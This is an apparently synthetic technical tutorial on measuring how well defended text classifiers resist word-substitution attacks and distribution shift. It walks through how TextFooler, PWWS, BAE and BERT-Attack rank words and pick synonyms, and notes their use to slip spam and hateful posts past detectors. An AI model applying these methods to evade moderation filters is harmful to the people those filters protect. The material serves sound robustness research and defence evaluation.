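# Robustness of defended text models under distribution shift and adaptive attacks

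## Word-substitution attacks and what it means for a defence to hold

A text classifier sorts text into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, or favourable and unfavourable reviews. Most current classifiers are neural networks that assign a probability to each class and output the most probable one. They are accurate on ordinary text, but replacing a few words with near-synonyms often changes their output, although a human reader would still take the text to mean the same thing. A word-substitution attack searches for such replacements. A text that is misclassified because of them is one kind of adversarial example, the general term for an input designed to cause an error.

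Spammers and people who post abuse can use word-substitution attacks to evade detection. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) describes a hateful post that a detector passes as harmless once a single insult is replaced with a milder one. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) aims meaning-preserving attacks at large language models that classify text from a written instruction, with no training for the particular task. Researchers have responded with several families of defences. A defended model is a classifier that they have trained, wrapped or filtered to resist such attacks. Defended models often score far better than ordinary ones against the usual attacks, but this improvement may not fully hold against an attacker who has studied the defence, or on texts from a new source, and measuring how much of it survives takes some care.

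### How a standard attack works

The best-known attack is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* It first ranks the words in a text by how much deleting each one changes the classifier's output, which takes one query per word. Suppose a classifier gives the review "a clumsy plot but a superb cast" a 0.94 probability of being positive. Deleting "superb" lowers the probability to 0.55, so that word has an importance of 0.39. Deleting "plot" lowers it only to 0.93, an importance of 0.01. If a deletion changes the predicted class, the formula also adds the rise in the other class's probability, which ranks that word higher. TextFooler excludes words such as "the" and "when" because replacing them tends to make the sentence ungrammatical.

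TextFooler then takes the most important word and collects up to 50 candidate replacements. It discards any that are a different part of speech from the original word. It also puts each candidate into the sentence, turns the old and new versions into numerical vectors with a separate neural network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, and discards the candidate if the vectors are too far apart. It then tests the remaining candidates on the classifier. If any of them changes the classifier's answer, the attack keeps the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original, and stops. If none does, it keeps the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word in the ranking. The attack fails if it runs out of words.

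One of the reviews that Jin and colleagues attacked read "the characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality". TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", which reversed the classifier's prediction. On a set of movie reviews averaging 20 words, the attack cut the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model that the team had adapted to the task, from 86.0% to 11.5%. It changed about one word in six and needed 166 queries per review on average. Much of the drop came from ranking the words, since accuracy fell only to 68.3% when the team changed the same proportion of words at random. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) describes the same measure of sensitivity, removing each word and observing the effect on the output.

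Why rank words at all, instead of trying every combination? Yoo and Qi (2021) give the arithmetic in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*. In a text of N words with M possible replacements each, every position offers M + 1 options, counting the original word. That makes (M + 1)^N texts, and taking away the unaltered one leaves

(M + 1)^N − 1.

With 20 words and 50 replacements each, this comes to about 1.4 × 10^34 texts. For the same review, TextFooler's one-word-at-a-time procedure needs 20 queries to rank the words and up to 50 more for each word, or about a thousand at most.

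Because of this shortcut, the attack can fail even when an untried combination of swaps would have flipped the classifier's answer. Only a successful attack is conclusive, since it proves that the classifier has a weak spot on that text. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) note in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, a benchmark of defences, that broader searches such as genetic algorithms usually fool a model more often but need many more queries. Any accuracy measured under attack is therefore an upper limit on the accuracy that would remain against the best possible swaps.

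### Where the replacements come from

Most word-substitution attacks share this outline but differ in where they get replacement words. TextFooler uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words with related meanings close together. Other researchers had tuned these embeddings for finding synonyms. TextFooler takes a word's nearest neighbours as candidate replacements, regardless of the sentence the word appears in.

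*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduces PWWS, an attack that replaces words with synonyms from WordNet, a large hand-built database of English. It can also replace the name of a person or place with another name of the same type that is common in texts of other classes. To decide which words to replace first, PWWS finds the synonym for each word that most lowers the probability of the correct class. It then multiplies that drop by a weight for the word's saliency, meaning how far the probability falls when an "unknown" marker replaces the word. Words that matter to the classifier and have a damaging synonym therefore go first. In one example, replacing "funny" with "laughable" changes the classifier's label for a review from positive, with 96.72% confidence, to negative, with 74.78% confidence.

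*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) blanks out the target word and uses BERT, which learned language partly by filling in such blanks, to suggest replacements that fit the sentence. For "The restaurant service was poor", a synonym list that ignores context may suggest "broke", where a context-aware choice would be "terrible". A word that fits the sentence can still change its meaning, and BERT may well suggest "bad" for "good", so BAE also filters by part of speech and sentence similarity. Some versions also insert new words beside the old ones. BERT-Attack, a closely related method, leaves the original word visible while BERT makes its suggestions. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) explain in *BERT-ATTACK* that if "cat" were blanked out of "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well.

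These programs have become the field's routine tests. *destroR* (2025) describes TextFooler and BAE as standard baselines, and *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) runs TextFooler and PWWS with the default settings of TextAttack, a public library of attacks. A standard attack here means a published attack that a tester runs with its usual settings and without regard to the defence. The same named attack can still differ in strength from one study to another. Jin and colleagues report 11.5% accuracy for BERT on movie reviews under TextFooler, while Garg and Ramakrishnan report 30.74% on the same collection with their own BERT and set-up. Filter settings alone can change the result considerably. When Jin and colleagues switched off the sentence-similarity check, accuracy fell from 11.5% to 6.2%. Comparisons are reliable only between models tested with the same attack under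 the same settings.

### What the attacker has access to

All the attacks so far need only black-box access, meaning that the attacker can submit texts and see the model's output probabilities but not its internals. With white-box access, the attacker also has the model's parameters and can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to each word's vector would affect the model's error. Usage varies, and *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls attacks that use the probabilities "grey-box" and keeps "black-box" for those where the attacker gets only the final answer.

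Gradients let an attacker rank all the words with one forward and one backward pass through the network, instead of deleting them one by one. When Yoo and Qi gave TextFooler this kind of ranking, the time to attack 1,000 movie reviews fell from 17,268 seconds to 8,760. But a black-box attack can still be stronger than a white-box one. *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2022) reports attacks on a BERT classifier on SST-2, a collection of short movie-review sentences. SemAttack, a white-box method, flipped 86.41% of the classifier's correct answers, while black-box TextFooler flipped 96.38%.

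### Scoring an attack

That last figure is an attack success rate, which is the percentage of initially correct classifications that the attack turns into errors. Clean accuracy is the percentage of unattacked test texts that the model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the percentage of all test texts that the model still classifies correctly after the attack has tried to alter each one.

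Any two of the three determine the third. Take n test texts, of which the model gets c right, and let the attack flip s of those c. Clean accuracy is c/n and the success rate is s/c. What remains is (c − s)/n, which is the same as (c/n) × (1 − s/c), or in words:

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

The BERT model of Yang and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 91.97% on SST-2, classifying about 802 of the 872 test sentences correctly. TextFooler changed the model's prediction on 96.38% of those, or about 773, leaving about 29 correct and an accuracy under attack of about 3.3%.

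Published success rates do not all use the same denominator. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) divides the number of flipped answers by all test texts, including those the model got wrong before the attack. By that definition, the same 773 flips give 88.6% instead of 96.4%. Accuracy under attack avoids this ambiguity and also reflects any clean accuracy that a defence loses, which the success rate alone does not. For example, an attack has a success rate of zero against a model that gets only half its texts right but never changes its answers under attack.

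An average can also hide which errors occur. Jin and colleagues attacked a fake-news detector and found it easy to make real articles look fake but much harder to make fake ones look real. Someone who worries only about fake stories being classified as real would learn little from the overall score. The same is true of a spam filter, where the attacker wants spam to be classified as legitimate.

### New data and informed attackers

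In the standard test, the test texts resemble the training texts and the attacker does not know about the defence. Both conditions make a good score easier to achieve. When the first does not hold, there is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested on. In the survey by Li, Liu and colleagues, the formal condition is a change in the probability distribution of the inputs, P₀(X) ≠ P̃(X), or of the correct labels, P₀(Y) ≠ P̃(Y), where P₀ is the source of the training data and P̃ is the new source. For example, a classifier trained on snippets by professional film critics may be tested on long reviews by ordinary viewers, or on restaurant reviews. The mix of labels can also shift, as when a filter trained on half spam and half legitimate mail is used on an inbox with very little spam.

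The survey also counts adversarial examples as a kind of distribution shift. This is defensible in theory, since attacked texts differ from training texts, but attacks and changes of source are better tested separately. An attack searches for the worst case, while a change of source isn't designed to make the model fail, so a defence may cope with one and not the other.

Without the second condition, the attack becomes adaptive. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one "constructed after a defense has been completely specified", by an adversary who uses knowledge of that defence. Under this definition, if the defender changes the defence after seeing the result, the old attack no longer counts and the tester has to build another. The only limits on the attacker are those in the threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to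 want, know and be allowed to do. For word substitution, the threat model has to cover which swaps are allowed and how many queries the attacker gets.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that a defender cannot expect the method to stay secret, except for a key that is easy to replace. Cryptographers have followed this principle since the nineteenth century. It applies even if the attacker has only black-box access to the model, so knowing how a defence works and seeing its parameters are separate assumptions. Carlini and colleagues also explain that testing a defence against attacks with default settings gives weak evidence of robustness, because designers tuned those attacks against existing defences. An attack may fail on a new defence simply because nobody has adjusted it yet.

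In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen defences they studied from leading machine-learning conferences, and reduced most of them to the accuracy of a baseline model. Almost all of the original papers had already included some adaptive testing. None of the thirteen was a defence against word substitution, so the result does not automatically apply to those defences. It does show that passing an adaptive test is weak evidence of robustness unless the attack was carefully designed, and the team found that this design work could not be automated.

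Knowledge and data can vary independently, which gives four cases:

| | Standard attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar data** | The usual published score | Shows what the attacker's knowledge costs the defence |
| **New data** | Shows what the change of source costs the defence | Both difficulties at once |

The lower right-hand cell is closest to a deployed spam filter, where the mail changes and the spammers adapt. It needs its own measurement because the two losses may not simply add up. In the lower row, clean accuracy matters as much as accuracy under attack. Suppose clean accuracy falls from 90% to 75% on new data while the attack's success rate stays at 40%. Accuracy under attack then falls from 54% to 45%, even though the attack is no more effective.

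When a tester runs several attacks, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends taking the best attack for each input. Two attacks might each leave 50% of the texts correctly classified. Accuracy against an attacker who can use both is then 50% if the attacks fail on the same texts, but zero if they fail on opposite halves. Reporting only the stronger attack's average would give 50% in both cases.

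### How much of the gain is left

A defended model's accuracy under attack shows how much the defence helps only when compared with the undefended model's. The robustness gain is the defended model's accuracy under attack minus the undefended model's. Yang and colleagues tested label smoothing, which trains the model on softened targets instead of all-or-nothing labels. With label smoothing, BERT's clean accuracy on SST-2 was 92.09% and TextFooler's success rate was 88.92%, which leaves an accuracy under attack of 10.2%. Without it, accuracy under attack was 3.3%, so the gain is 6.9 percentage points.

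The share of its gain that a defence keeps under a harder test is the gain in that test divided by the gain in the standard test. In the benchmark by Li, Xu and colleagues, the strongest defence on AG News, a collection of news items in four topics, was FreeLB++, which trains the model on deliberately disturbed word vectors. Under TextFooler, plain BERT kept 19.1% accuracy and the defended model 51.5%, a gain of 32.4 points. Under BERT-Attack, the figures were 27.2% and 41.8%, a gain of 14.6 points, so FreeLB++ kept 14.6/32.4, or 45%, of its gain. BERT-Attack is a different standard attack, not an adaptive one, but the calculation is the same for any pair of tests.

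More than half of the defence's advantage disappeared under BERT-Attack, although the defended model's own accuracy fell by only about a fifth, from 51.5% to 41.8%. The advantage shrank by more because BERT-Attack was the weaker attack against the undefended model, whose accuracy rose. The undefended model therefore has to be evaluated on the harder test too. When an adaptive attack exploits a component that the undefended model lacks, there may be nothing to adapt, and the undefended model's score under the standard attack is then the sensible baseline.

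A share of 100% means the defence helps as much in the harder test as in the standard one. Zero means it doesn't help in the harder test, and a negative share means the undefended model does better there. The share is unreliable when the original gain is small. A two-point change in the harder test would move the share by 29 percentage points for label smoothing, but by only about six for FreeLB++.

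## Training a defended classifier and recording its standard score

A tester first needs a defended model, an undefended model trained on the same data, and a reliable standard score for both. Most defences against word substitution are some form of adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from both the original training texts and altered versions of them. The methods differ in how they alter the texts, and each relies on an assumption that an attacker or a new source of data can violate.

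### The min-max objective

Training adjusts a classifier's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong it is. The usual loss for one text is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. A review with p = 0.94 has a loss of 0.06. If swapping one word lowers p to 0.40, the loss rises to 0.92. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the texts as written. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst losses that the allowed swaps can cause:

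min over θ of E [ max over x′ ∈ S(x) of L(f(x′), y) ].

Here θ is the parameters of the classifier f, E is the average over training texts x with labels y, L is the loss, and S(x) is the set of all texts that allowed swaps can produce from x. The inner maximization is an attack, which looks for the text x′ in S(x) with the highest loss. The outer minimization trains the classifier against that attack. The two steps have to alternate because every change to θ can change which x′ has the highest loss.

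The inner search takes fairly little computation with images, because pixel values vary continuously and the gradient shows which small change increases the error. Words can't be changed in such small steps, so an attack has to try actual replacements. For IMDB, a collection of long film reviews, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, put the average number of possible versions of one review at 6^108, or about 10^84. Heuristics shorten the search, but Yoo and Qi note that it can still take tens of thousands of passes through the model to produce one attacked text. The sentence encoder that filters the candidates can also take up 9 GB of the graphics memory needed to train the model.

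Every practical method therefore uses a weaker inner search. Such a search finds a loss below the true maximum, so training can reduce that loss while leaving a worse x′ that someone else could find.

### Training on attacked texts

The most direct approach, called adversarial data augmentation, is to attack the training texts, keep their original labels, and train on both the original and attacked versions. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* tests this with BERT on SST-2, adding one to four attacked versions of each sentence. Robustness improved at first, then levelled off once the training set reached four or five times its original size.

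A2T, short for "Attacking to Training", is Yoo and Qi's version. It renews the attacked texts as the model changes:

1. Train on the ordinary data for one epoch, meaning one pass through the training set.
2. Shuffle the training set and attack its texts one after another, using the model in its current state, until the successful attacks amount to 20% of the training set. Skip any text on which the attack fails.
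3. Add the attacked texts to the full training set and train for one epoch, giving the loss on original and attacked texts equal weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 twice, with new attacked texts each time.

The 20% is a tuned setting. When Yoo and Qi varied it from 0 to 100% on IMDB, 20% gave the most robust model.

To make the repeated attacks affordable, A2T ranks words by gradient. If eᵢ is the vector for word i, with components eᵢ₁, eᵢ₂ and so on, the word's importance is

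I(xᵢ) = |∂L/∂eᵢ₁| + |∂L/∂eᵢ₂| + …

A word scores high if small changes to its vector would change the loss a lot. A2T also looks up synonyms in a precomputed table and checks sentence similarity with DistilBERT, a small language model that needs a tenth of the usual encoder's memory. A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, about a third of TextFooler's time.

All such training is based on the assumption that a future attacker's swaps will resemble those in the training attack. This assumption can fail if an attacker uses a different source of synonyms, looser filters or a more thorough search. It can also fail if new data relies on words that the training attack never replaced.

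### How far A2T's protection reached

Yoo and Qi tested this with 1,000 texts from each of four collections: IMDB, MR (short film reviews), Yelp (business reviews), and SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. One of the attacks, PSO, searches with a population of altered texts and takes synonyms from a dictionary that A2T does not use. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, first for ordinary BERT, then for BERT after A2T training.

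| Attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T's own attack | 42.9 → 12.7 | 20.9 → 13.2 | 25.4 → 11.5 | 53.3 → 15.6 |
| TextFooler | 85.0 → 66.0 | 91.6 → 90.6 | 55.9 → 57.9 | 97.5 → 92.2 |
| PWWS | 87.5 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 80.4 | 67.9 → 65.4 | 98.5 → 97.5 |
| BAE | 60.5 → 46.7 | 52.6 → 51.5 | 37.8 → 34.4 | 76.7 → 75.9 |
| PSO | 43.8 → 16.5 | 81.6 → 73.2 | 40.3 → 26.4 | 92.1 → 89.1 |

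Yoo and Qi stress that A2T training lowered the success rate of these four published attacks almost everywhere. It did so in 59 of 64 comparisons, counting a second model and a second version of A2T, but many of the reductions are tiny. If the success rates cover only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack, they can be converted into accuracy under attack. The gain in accuracy against TextFooler can then be compared with the gain against A2T's own attack. It was about 63% as large on IMDB, 14% on SNLI and 13% on MR. On Yelp the figure was −13%, meaning that A2T training made the model slightly less accurate under TextFooler.

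Some of this loss reflects the strength of the attacks. Yoo and Qi gave their own attack, A2T, strict filters, so TextFooler is a harder test for any model. The source of the synonyms can hardly explain the loss, since TextFooler and A2T both take them from the same kind of word embeddings. PSO uses a dictionary instead, yet its success rate on IMDB fell by 62%, far more than TextFooler's. Whether an attack shares a synonym source with the training attack is therefore a poor guide to how well protection carries over to it.

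A second version of the method, A2T-MLM, uses BERT to choose the replacement words. Training with it cut the success rate of the same attack on IMDB from 76.6% to 48.3%, but TextFooler's success rate rose from 85.0% to 88.2% on IMDB and from 55.9% to 67.7% on Yelp. Clean accuracy fell on all four datasets. Yoo and Qi suspect that BERT's replacements often change a text's meaning, which would make some training labels wrong.

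Their experiments also show that testing a defence on a fixed file of attacked texts will overestimate its robustness, possibly by a great deal. The A2T-trained model correctly classified 94% of 1,000 altered IMDB reviews with which TextFooler had fooled the ordinary model. But when TextFooler attacked the trained model directly, it still succeeded 66% of the time. The stored reviews were aimed at the ordinary model's weaknesses, so a tester has to run the attack again on each model.

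Training can also improve robustness without using attacked texts. Translating training reviews into German and back lowered the success rate of the A2T attack on IMDB from 42.9% to 33.1%. A model trained this way is a useful extra baseline because it separates the benefit of attacked texts from the benefit of more varied ones. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) studies the same question of carry-over, under the name "robustness transfer", in models that rank search results or rate the answers of other models.

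### Perturbing word vectors

A second family of methods skips the search for real words. The classifier turns each word into a vector before doing anything else, and vectors, unlike words, can change by small amounts. PGD (projected gradient descent), a method from image recognition, adds a perturbation δ to the vectors of a text and increases the loss step by step:

δₜ₊₁ = Π(δₜ + α gₜ/‖gₜ‖).

The gradient gₜ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and α is the step length. If δ grows longer than a limit ε, the projection Π shortens it to ε. After a few steps, the model trains on the perturbed vectors. The FreeLB variant also trains on the perturbations from the intermediate steps, which makes fuller use of the same calculations. *FreeLB* (2019) presents the method as a way to improve accuracy on ordinary text and explicitly does not address security.

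In their 2021 benchmark, Li and colleagues point out that FreeLB users usually keep ε very small, for example 0.01. With this limit, BERT trained with PGD had 21.8% accuracy on AG News under TextFooler, barely above the undefended model's 19.1%. Accuracy rose to 43.6% with ε = 0.1 and 45.2% with no limit. FreeLB++ is FreeLB without the limit and with more steps.

Once the limit is gone, the number of steps decides how far the search can reach. Each step lengthens δ by at most α, so after t steps

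‖δₜ‖ ≤ ‖δ₀‖ + tα.

Robustness peaked at 10 steps for PGD and 30 for FreeLB and declined with more steps, perhaps because the perturbed vectors no longer resembled the original text. Two studies that both report "PGD training" can therefore be using defences of very different strength.

These methods assume that a ball around a word's vector covers the swaps an attacker will make. The ball includes many points that correspond to no word, and it may still exclude a real synonym. Dong and colleagues tried balls of several sizes when training an LSTM, an older type of neural network, on IMDB. The best size kept 20.1% accuracy under a genetic attack, which creates new altered texts by combining the most damaging ones so far. A ball requires no list of synonyms, so the defence does not depend on guessing which list the attacker will use. On data from a new source, the defence is likely to be weakest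 for words that were rare in training, because training barely explored the regions around them.

### Searching among a word's synonyms

ASCC, the defence that Dong and colleagues propose, replaces the ball with a tighter region. It takes the vectors v₁ to vₙ of a word and its synonyms and considers every weighted average of them:

v̂ = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ, with every wⱼ ≥ 0 and w₁ + … + wₙ = 1.

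These averages form the convex hull, the smallest region that contains all the vectors and every straight line between them. For "good" with the synonyms "fine" and "decent", it is a triangle. ASCC then uses gradients to search for the weights that degrade the classifier most. Because a point in the middle of the triangle doesn't correspond to a real word, ASCC penalizes spreading the weights, which pushes the search towards the corners. Under PWWS, a classifier on IMDB kept 75.7% accuracy with the penalty and 61.6% without it.

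Training the LSTM with ASCC instead of balls raised its accuracy under attack from 20.1% to 79.0%. On BERT, ASCC raised accuracy under the genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.2% to 77.5%. For a film site, that many extra mistakes on ordinary reviews would be worth accepting only if it expected many attacks.

DNE also works with the convex hull. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, draw the weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating positive numbers that add up to one. From each random point, a gradient search moves towards points where the model's loss is higher, and the model trains on all the points along the way. During training the hull also includes the synonyms of the synonyms, because the defended model draws random points again when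 it classifies a text. If an attacker has replaced "good" with "decent", the model will draw from the neighbours of "decent", some of which are not neighbours of "good". Leaving out this extension lowered accuracy on IMDB under the genetic attack from 75.4% to 30.4%.

At test time, DNE averages predictions over 16 randomly perturbed copies of the text, so it is partly a randomised defence and should be tested with an attack that accounts for the randomness. In the standard test, DNE raised an LSTM's accuracy on IMDB under the PWWS attack from 0.2% to 82.3%, while clean accuracy fell only from 89.8% to 88.2%.

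Both results depend on the defences having trained with the same synonym list that the attacker used, as Li and colleagues point out. In practice, a defender can't force an attacker to use the same list, so Li and colleagues gave the two sides different lists. The lists still overlapped. About 70% of the words in the defender's list also had entries in the attacker's, and for those words the attacker's list contained 73% of the defender's synonyms. The results are for BERT on AG News under TextFooler, where the undefended model scored 19.1%.

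| Defence | Same list as the attacker | Different list | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNE | 44.9% | 28.7% | 37% |
| ASCC | 39.0% | 28.2% | 46% |

More than half of each defence's gain came from access to the attacker's list. Data from a new source can weaken a defence in a similar way, even without an attacker. If a word has no entry in the list, its hull shrinks to a single point and training does nothing to protect it. A word's entry may also fit a different sense, because the list ignores context. Certified training, which aims to prove that no listed swap can change the answer, also depends on the list. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), for instance, takes a word's nearest neighbours as its synonyms.

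### Two benchmarks and a rerun

Before 2021, most papers tested their own defence with their own attack settings. Li and colleagues tested eleven defences on BERT against the same three attacks, using 1,000 test texts each from AG News and IMDB. The attacks could try up to 50 synonyms per word and change up to 30% of the words in AG News texts and 10% in the much longer IMDB reviews. On IMDB under TextFooler, accuracy was 10.3% for the undefended model, 26.0% with PGD and 45.3% with FreeLB++. Adding attacked texts to the training set raised accuracy to 19.0% under TextFooler but only to 7.4% under BERT-Attack, where the undefended model scored 5.8%.

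The benchmark is now mostly of historical interest because it covers only two datasets and no defence from after 2021. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) extended it to six datasets, including film reviews, paraphrase detection and commonsense questions. They tested seven existing defences and a variant of their own on models with up to 567 million parameters. They used entire test sets and ran TextFooler with the TextAttack library's default settings.

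In their tests on SST-2, ordinary BERT kept 6.59% accuracy under TextFooler, and PGD training raised this to only 8.73%, or from 120 to 159 correct answers on 1,821 test sentences. When Wang and Lin timed the same training on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, PGD took 6.3 times as long as ordinary training. PGD also made some models less accurate under attack. On MR, the accuracy of DeBERTa, a newer model of the same family, fell from 9.94% to 5.35%. Only high-temperature training went above 40% on SST-2, but it alters the confidence scores that TextFooler uses to guide its attack, so the result needs a separate check.

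A gain of 2.14 points is too small to reliably estimate what share of it is kept, so a tester with a gain this small should report the gains in points and omit the share.

PGD did much better in the earlier benchmark partly because AG News is a different task and the cap on changed words made the attack easier to resist. How far the search could reach may also matter. Wang and Lin set the limit ε at 1, but they started from a perturbation of 0.05 and took five steps of 0.03, so by the inequality above, δ could never exceed 0.2. Li and colleagues got their best results with 10 to 30 steps.

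Wang and Lin also co-wrote *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, which reruns several of the same defences with the same test set, BERT model and default attack. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2.

| Training | Wang and Lin | *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 6.59% | 6.32% |
| PGD | 8.73% | 12.63% |
| FreeLB | 8.57% | 10.76% |
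| Flooding-X | 11.64% | 4.12% |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 15.54% | 18.07% |

The two studies report closely matching results for the undefended models, but PGD's gain is 2.1 points in one study and 6.3 in the other. Flooding-X, which stops training from pushing the loss below a set level, helps in the first and hurts in the second. Since the test sentences and the attack are the same, these differences most likely come from training, through either its settings or chance. One training run per defence is therefore too few. Yoo and Qi trained each model three times from different random starting points, which is a reasonable minimum.

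The rerun accompanies a new defence, PURE, which removes the direction of greatest variation from each text's word vectors. PURE needs no attacked texts and reached 30.37% in the same test. Part of that score comes from a randomised calculation, since an exact one gave 24.49%. Randomness can disrupt an attack without making the model less sensitive to word swaps, so the lower figure may be safer to use.

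### What else moves the score

Changing the attack's settings affects some defences more than others. Zhou and colleagues ran the genetic attack on IMDB with and without a language model that filters out replacements unsuited to the context, which removes about 65% of the candidates. Without the filter, the accuracy of an LSTM with ordinary adversarial training fell from 56.6% to 32.0%, while DNE's fell only from 80.5% to 77.2%, so DNE's lead grew from 24 points to 45.

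How a defence presents its output can matter even more. SAFER classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and combines the results. Li and colleagues tested it on AG News under TextFooler and found that, with the same trained classifier, accuracy was 31.8% when they averaged the copies' scores and 78.6% when they used voting. Voting produces scores so close to 0 or 1 that a single swap rarely changes them, which leaves the attack with too little information to continue. They recommend averaging when comparing defences, and a tester who finds a voting defence should at least report both figures.

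The choice of test texts adds ordinary sampling error. If a model gets a share p of n random texts right, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 1,000 texts and an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is 3.1 points either way, so small differences between defences in the 2021 benchmark mean little. Wang and Lin argue for attacking whole test sets, which is sound when the texts are short. On IMDB, TextFooler needed about 1,026 queries per review against FreeLB++, so attacking all 25,000 test reviews would take about 26 million queries. A random sample is more sensible there, provided that every model is attacked on the same sample.

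The standard score depends on the query limit. Greedy attacks, which replace one word at a time, first use one query per word to rank the words, which puts them at a disadvantage on long texts (*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, 2025). The average IMDB review in the 2021 benchmark has 208 words, so with a limit of 200 queries the attack would end before its first replacement, and the model would look perfectly robust. Li and colleagues set the limit at 50 times the number of words, or 10,400 queries for such a review. That is ample for a greedy attack, but genetic and similar searches did poorly under it in preliminary tests. Li and colleagues left those attacks out, so the standard score describes resistance to greedy attacks.

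A small budget also makes attacks change more words. *LBA* (2026) compares attacks that see only the classifier's final answer. HQA-Attack, an older attack in that comparison, changed 25% of the words under a small budget and 16% under a larger one. If the tester also limits the share of changed words, say to 20%, the budget can determine whether the same attack counts as a success.

Wang and Lin observe that TextAttack contains only attacks from before 2021. *RTD-Guard* (2026), which presents a detector for attacked texts, still uses TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and a stricter version of TextFooler, all from that library. Old attacks are acceptable for a reference score, where comparability matters more than strength. But a good score in 2026 still means resistance to methods that are more than five years old and that every recent defence has had the chance to adjust to.

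### What to write down

For both the defended and the undefended model, the tester should record clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and the number of texts used to compute each figure. The tester should also record the spread of these accuracies over several training runs, because the two studies of SST-2 show how misleading a single run can be. For perturbation methods, the tester should include the step length, the number of steps and the limit ε. For ASCC, DNE and certified training, the tester should include the synonym list and its overlap with the attacker's.

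For the attack, the record should include the software version, the source and number of synonyms, the similarity threshold, the largest share of words that may change, and the query limit. Average query counts are also useful, with a note on whether they cover all attacks or only successful ones, since studies differ on this.

Finally, the tester should keep the result and the altered version of every text. The worst-case score requires the individual results, and the altered versions are the only way to check later whether a "successful" attack preserved the text's meaning.

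## Checking that the attacked texts keep their meaning

Accuracy under attack is a fair measure of robustness only if the original label is still correct for the altered text. If an attack turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one, a classifier that switches from "positive" to "negative" is right, but the standard score counts the switch as an error. The tester therefore has to find out for how many altered texts the original label is still correct.

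### How a synonym can change the right answer

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the TextFooler attack changed a review's praise from "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, and most readers would probably agree that the new text is negative.

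Changing a word can alter the correct label even more easily in entailment tasks. In MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) includes a pair in which the first sentence has a woman smiling and the second has her looking pleased. BAE replaced "smiled" with "shuddered". The model answered "contradiction", which was now correct, but this was counted as a successful attack. In another pair, the speaker describes sitting on a sofa, and the second sentence denies ever doing so. PWWS changed "don't ever" to "don't always", which removes the contradiction. PWWS also changed "three strategies" to "leash strategies", because "leash" is an old word for a set of three, but few readers would understand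 this.

A change to a text can preserve its correct label but not its meaning, or the reverse. Changing "Wednesday" to "Thursday" in a news item alters a fact but not the topic. Morris and colleagues point out that "wherefore" means "why", yet swapping them could change the correct label for a classifier that separates modern from early modern English. A robustness score depends on the correct label staying the same, and similarity of meaning is only a proxy for that.

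Label changes can also make a model look more robust than it is. Yoo and Qi suggest that a weaker model may miss the change and give the old answer.

### What human readers found

Jin and colleagues had human judges rate each text altered by TextFooler as similar to the original (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The averages were 0.91 for short film reviews and 0.86 for SNLI. Morris and colleagues object that two passages that differ by a few words are "similar" even when one of those words reverses the meaning. They asked instead whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 means "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and an earlier genetic attack averaged 2.70.

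Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, showed judges single word swaps, highlighted in a few words of context. The average rating reached at least "somewhat agree" for 24% of TextFooler's swaps, 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's. Most attacks make several swaps, and if a share q of swaps is acceptable and swaps are independent, the probability that all i swaps in an attack are acceptable is qⁱ. For TextFooler that is 24% with one swap, 6% with two and 1.4% with three. Averaging over the number of words changed, Hauser and colleagues estimate that only 1% to 4% of successful attacks preserve the meaning.

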